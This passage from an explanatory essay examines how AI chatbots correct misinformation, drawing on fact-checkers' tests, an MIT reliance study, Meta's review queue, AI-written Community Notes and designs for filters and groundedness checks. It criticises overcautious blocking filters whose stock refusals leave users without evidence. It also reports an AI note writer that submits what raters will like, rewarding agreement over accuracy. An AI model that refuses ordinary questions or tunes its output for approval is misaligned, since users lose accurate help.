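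Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. About four-fifths of the errors concerned pictures or videos, which NPR's questions did not cover. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI also said the test did not reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience.

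The timing may explain more of the difference. Full Fact asked its first questions before it had published its fact-checks, when a chatbot searching the web might find only the rumour. Some models corrected themselves after publication, often citing Full Fact's articles. Others didn't, and Grok corrected one false statement about Zohran Mamdani but added another, that he was not the mayor of New York. A chatbot's ability to correct a new falsehood therefore depends partly on whether a person has already investigated it. If AI companies draw readers away from fact-checkers without paying for their work, chatbots' corrections could get worse.

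A company that learns of a bad answer can also remove it. After NPR told Microsoft which questions its search summaries had got wrong, those questions no longer produced a summary. Removing a summary is safer than repeating propaganda, but it leaves the user without a correction.

### Relying on the chatbot

Even accurate corrections might leave people less able to judge claims for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, MIT Media Lab, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone.

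With the chatbot's help, participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone right after the discussion, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower by the fourth week than in the first session. Nearly all the decline came from failing to spot fakes.

This is weaker evidence of lasting harm than it sounds. Participants were only 6.8 points less accurate at the start of the final session, before any help, than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence explains at least part of the larger drop. The study had no comparison group doing the same tasks without AI, and 28 of the original 105 volunteers dropped out.

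The researchers had also removed in advance the items the chatbot misjudged, so it nearly always pushed people towards the right answer. When participants started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations. People that willing to follow a chatbot would presumably also follow it when it was wrong.

How the chatbot argued may matter. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before it helped them, and those whose chatbot gave the answer immediately tended to be worse. These correlations come from a search through 21 conversational strategies, so some may be due to chance. Either way, the study is a poor argument for blocking, because a user who gets a stock refusal has no evidence to examine and learns nothing about how to judge the next claim.

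### Sending claims to people

Human fact-checks did much better than ChatGPT's in DeVerna's experiment, so an operator might refer doubtful answers to people. Meta did this with posts on a huge scale. Its software identified likely misinformation and queued it for fact-checkers, with viral posts first. The company told the Oversight Board that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of the queued posts.

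Meta said that most of those posts weren't false, but gave no evidence. Meta could also show a post to fewer people while it was in the queue. An accurate post could therefore lose readers because software flagged it as possibly false, without a person ever deciding whether it was true.

A chatbot's operator would face the same shortage. The filter in the earlier example flagged 47,600 of every million messages. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim for professional checking, and at that rate, checking one claim from each flagged message would cost about $357,000. Users would also have to wait, and few would come back the next day to find out whether a vaccine is safe.

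Reviewing claims makes more sense than reviewing individual messages. Thousands of people may ask whether vaccines cause autism, and one careful assessment could inform the answers to all of them. Reviewers would start with claims that are common and could do serious harm, and the chatbot would answer everything else with its own account of the evidence. Such reviews wouldn't help with a new rumour in its first hours.

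### Community Notes

In Community Notes, which X started in 2021, volunteers write notes on posts, and a note is shown only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) covers the system's first four years, up to January 2025, and reports about 1.6 million notes on about a million posts.

Only 8.3% of the notes proposed on X ever appeared, and only 13.55% of the posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. Notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, while research has found that a post typically reaches 80% of its audience within about 15 hours. In X's own experiments, however, people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post.

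Volunteers have trouble agreeing about politics. In August 2023, Donald Trump posted his police mugshot with a caption about election interference, and volunteers wrote 90 notes on it, none of which appeared. Mohammadi and colleagues also cite research showing that accurate notes are less likely to appear on more polarising subjects.

This silence is partly an advantage for contested claims, because the system usually gives no verdict when informed people disagree, as a cautious filter should. But it responds to disagreement among users, not experts. It can give no verdict on a settled fact because one political side rejects it, and it could approve a note that both sides find plausible but specialists would dispute.

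AI has since taken over much of the writing. In September 2025 X began letting AI systems propose notes, though people still decide which appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues built the largest of these systems at SpaceXAI. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), they report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared. Its note came first on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had only notes by AI and 30% had only notes by people.

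*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested another AI writer and found that 13.07% of its notes earned a helpful rating, a higher share than 84.7% of human writers achieved. The AI did this even though it tended to submit notes late, when fewer people were left to rate them.

More and faster notes improve coverage and reduce delay, but people still need to rate them. More than half of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than 10 ratings, roughly the minimum a note needs to appear. SpaceXAI's system is meant to save raters' time by drafting several notes, submitting the ones it predicts people will like, and deleting those that are rated poorly. This is efficient, but it rewards agreement more directly than accuracy. An accurate note that one political side dislikes could be deleted before many people have rated it.

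A chatbot's answer is usually private, so no crowd can rate it. But an operator could invite people with opposing views to rate short public explanations of common disputes, such as a summary of the evidence for and against a laboratory leak. The chatbot could then use the explanations that both sides considered fair.

### Filtering less

An operator can also limit a blocking filter to answers likely to get someone hurt soon, such as directions for mixing toxic chemicals or a fatal dose presented as safe. The filter would ignore claims about where a virus came from, whether a mandate worked or who won an award. The operator could start from BingoGuard's distinction between discussing a dangerous act, as in an article about people who drank bleach as a cure, and telling the reader how to do it.

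A policy that covered only instructions would miss false assurances of safety, such as "Bleach and ammonia are safe to mix", which the filter should stop. Covering them would again require a factual judgment. The operator can keep that judgment manageable by listing specific hazards on which toxicologists and doctors agree, instead of relying on the filter to recognise danger in general.

A filter like this would let through many harmful falsehoods. An essay claiming that a vaccine causes infertility contains no instructions, but it could still persuade someone to refuse the vaccine. The operator would rely on the chatbot to correct the claim, which the 2026 tests suggest it will do often, though not always. But the filter wouldn't block the early warnings about myocarditis, because a report of chest pain after an injection is neither a dangerous instruction nor a false assurance.

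The operator could also run a groundedness check, which tests whether the cited sources support a claim rather than whether the claim is true. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations.

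A filter that blocked every answer with an unsupported claim would block far too many answers. If each answer contained ten claims, and each claim independently had a one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, only about 31% of answers would pass, or (8/9)^10. It would be better to mark the unsupported sentence, or have the chatbot either find a source for the sentence or delete it.

An answer can also be grounded in a bad source. According to NewsGuard, when Microsoft's Copilot was asked how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president, it cited an article claiming 8 million signatures. The article came from a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

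Checking a chatbot's answers against documents works much better when a responsible person has chosen the documents. An election office that gives its chatbot the official calendar can check every polling date the chatbot gives against it. When the calendar changes, the check uses the new dates the same day, without anyone retraining a filter. On the open web, nobody has chosen the documents, so the chatbot has to judge its sources itself.
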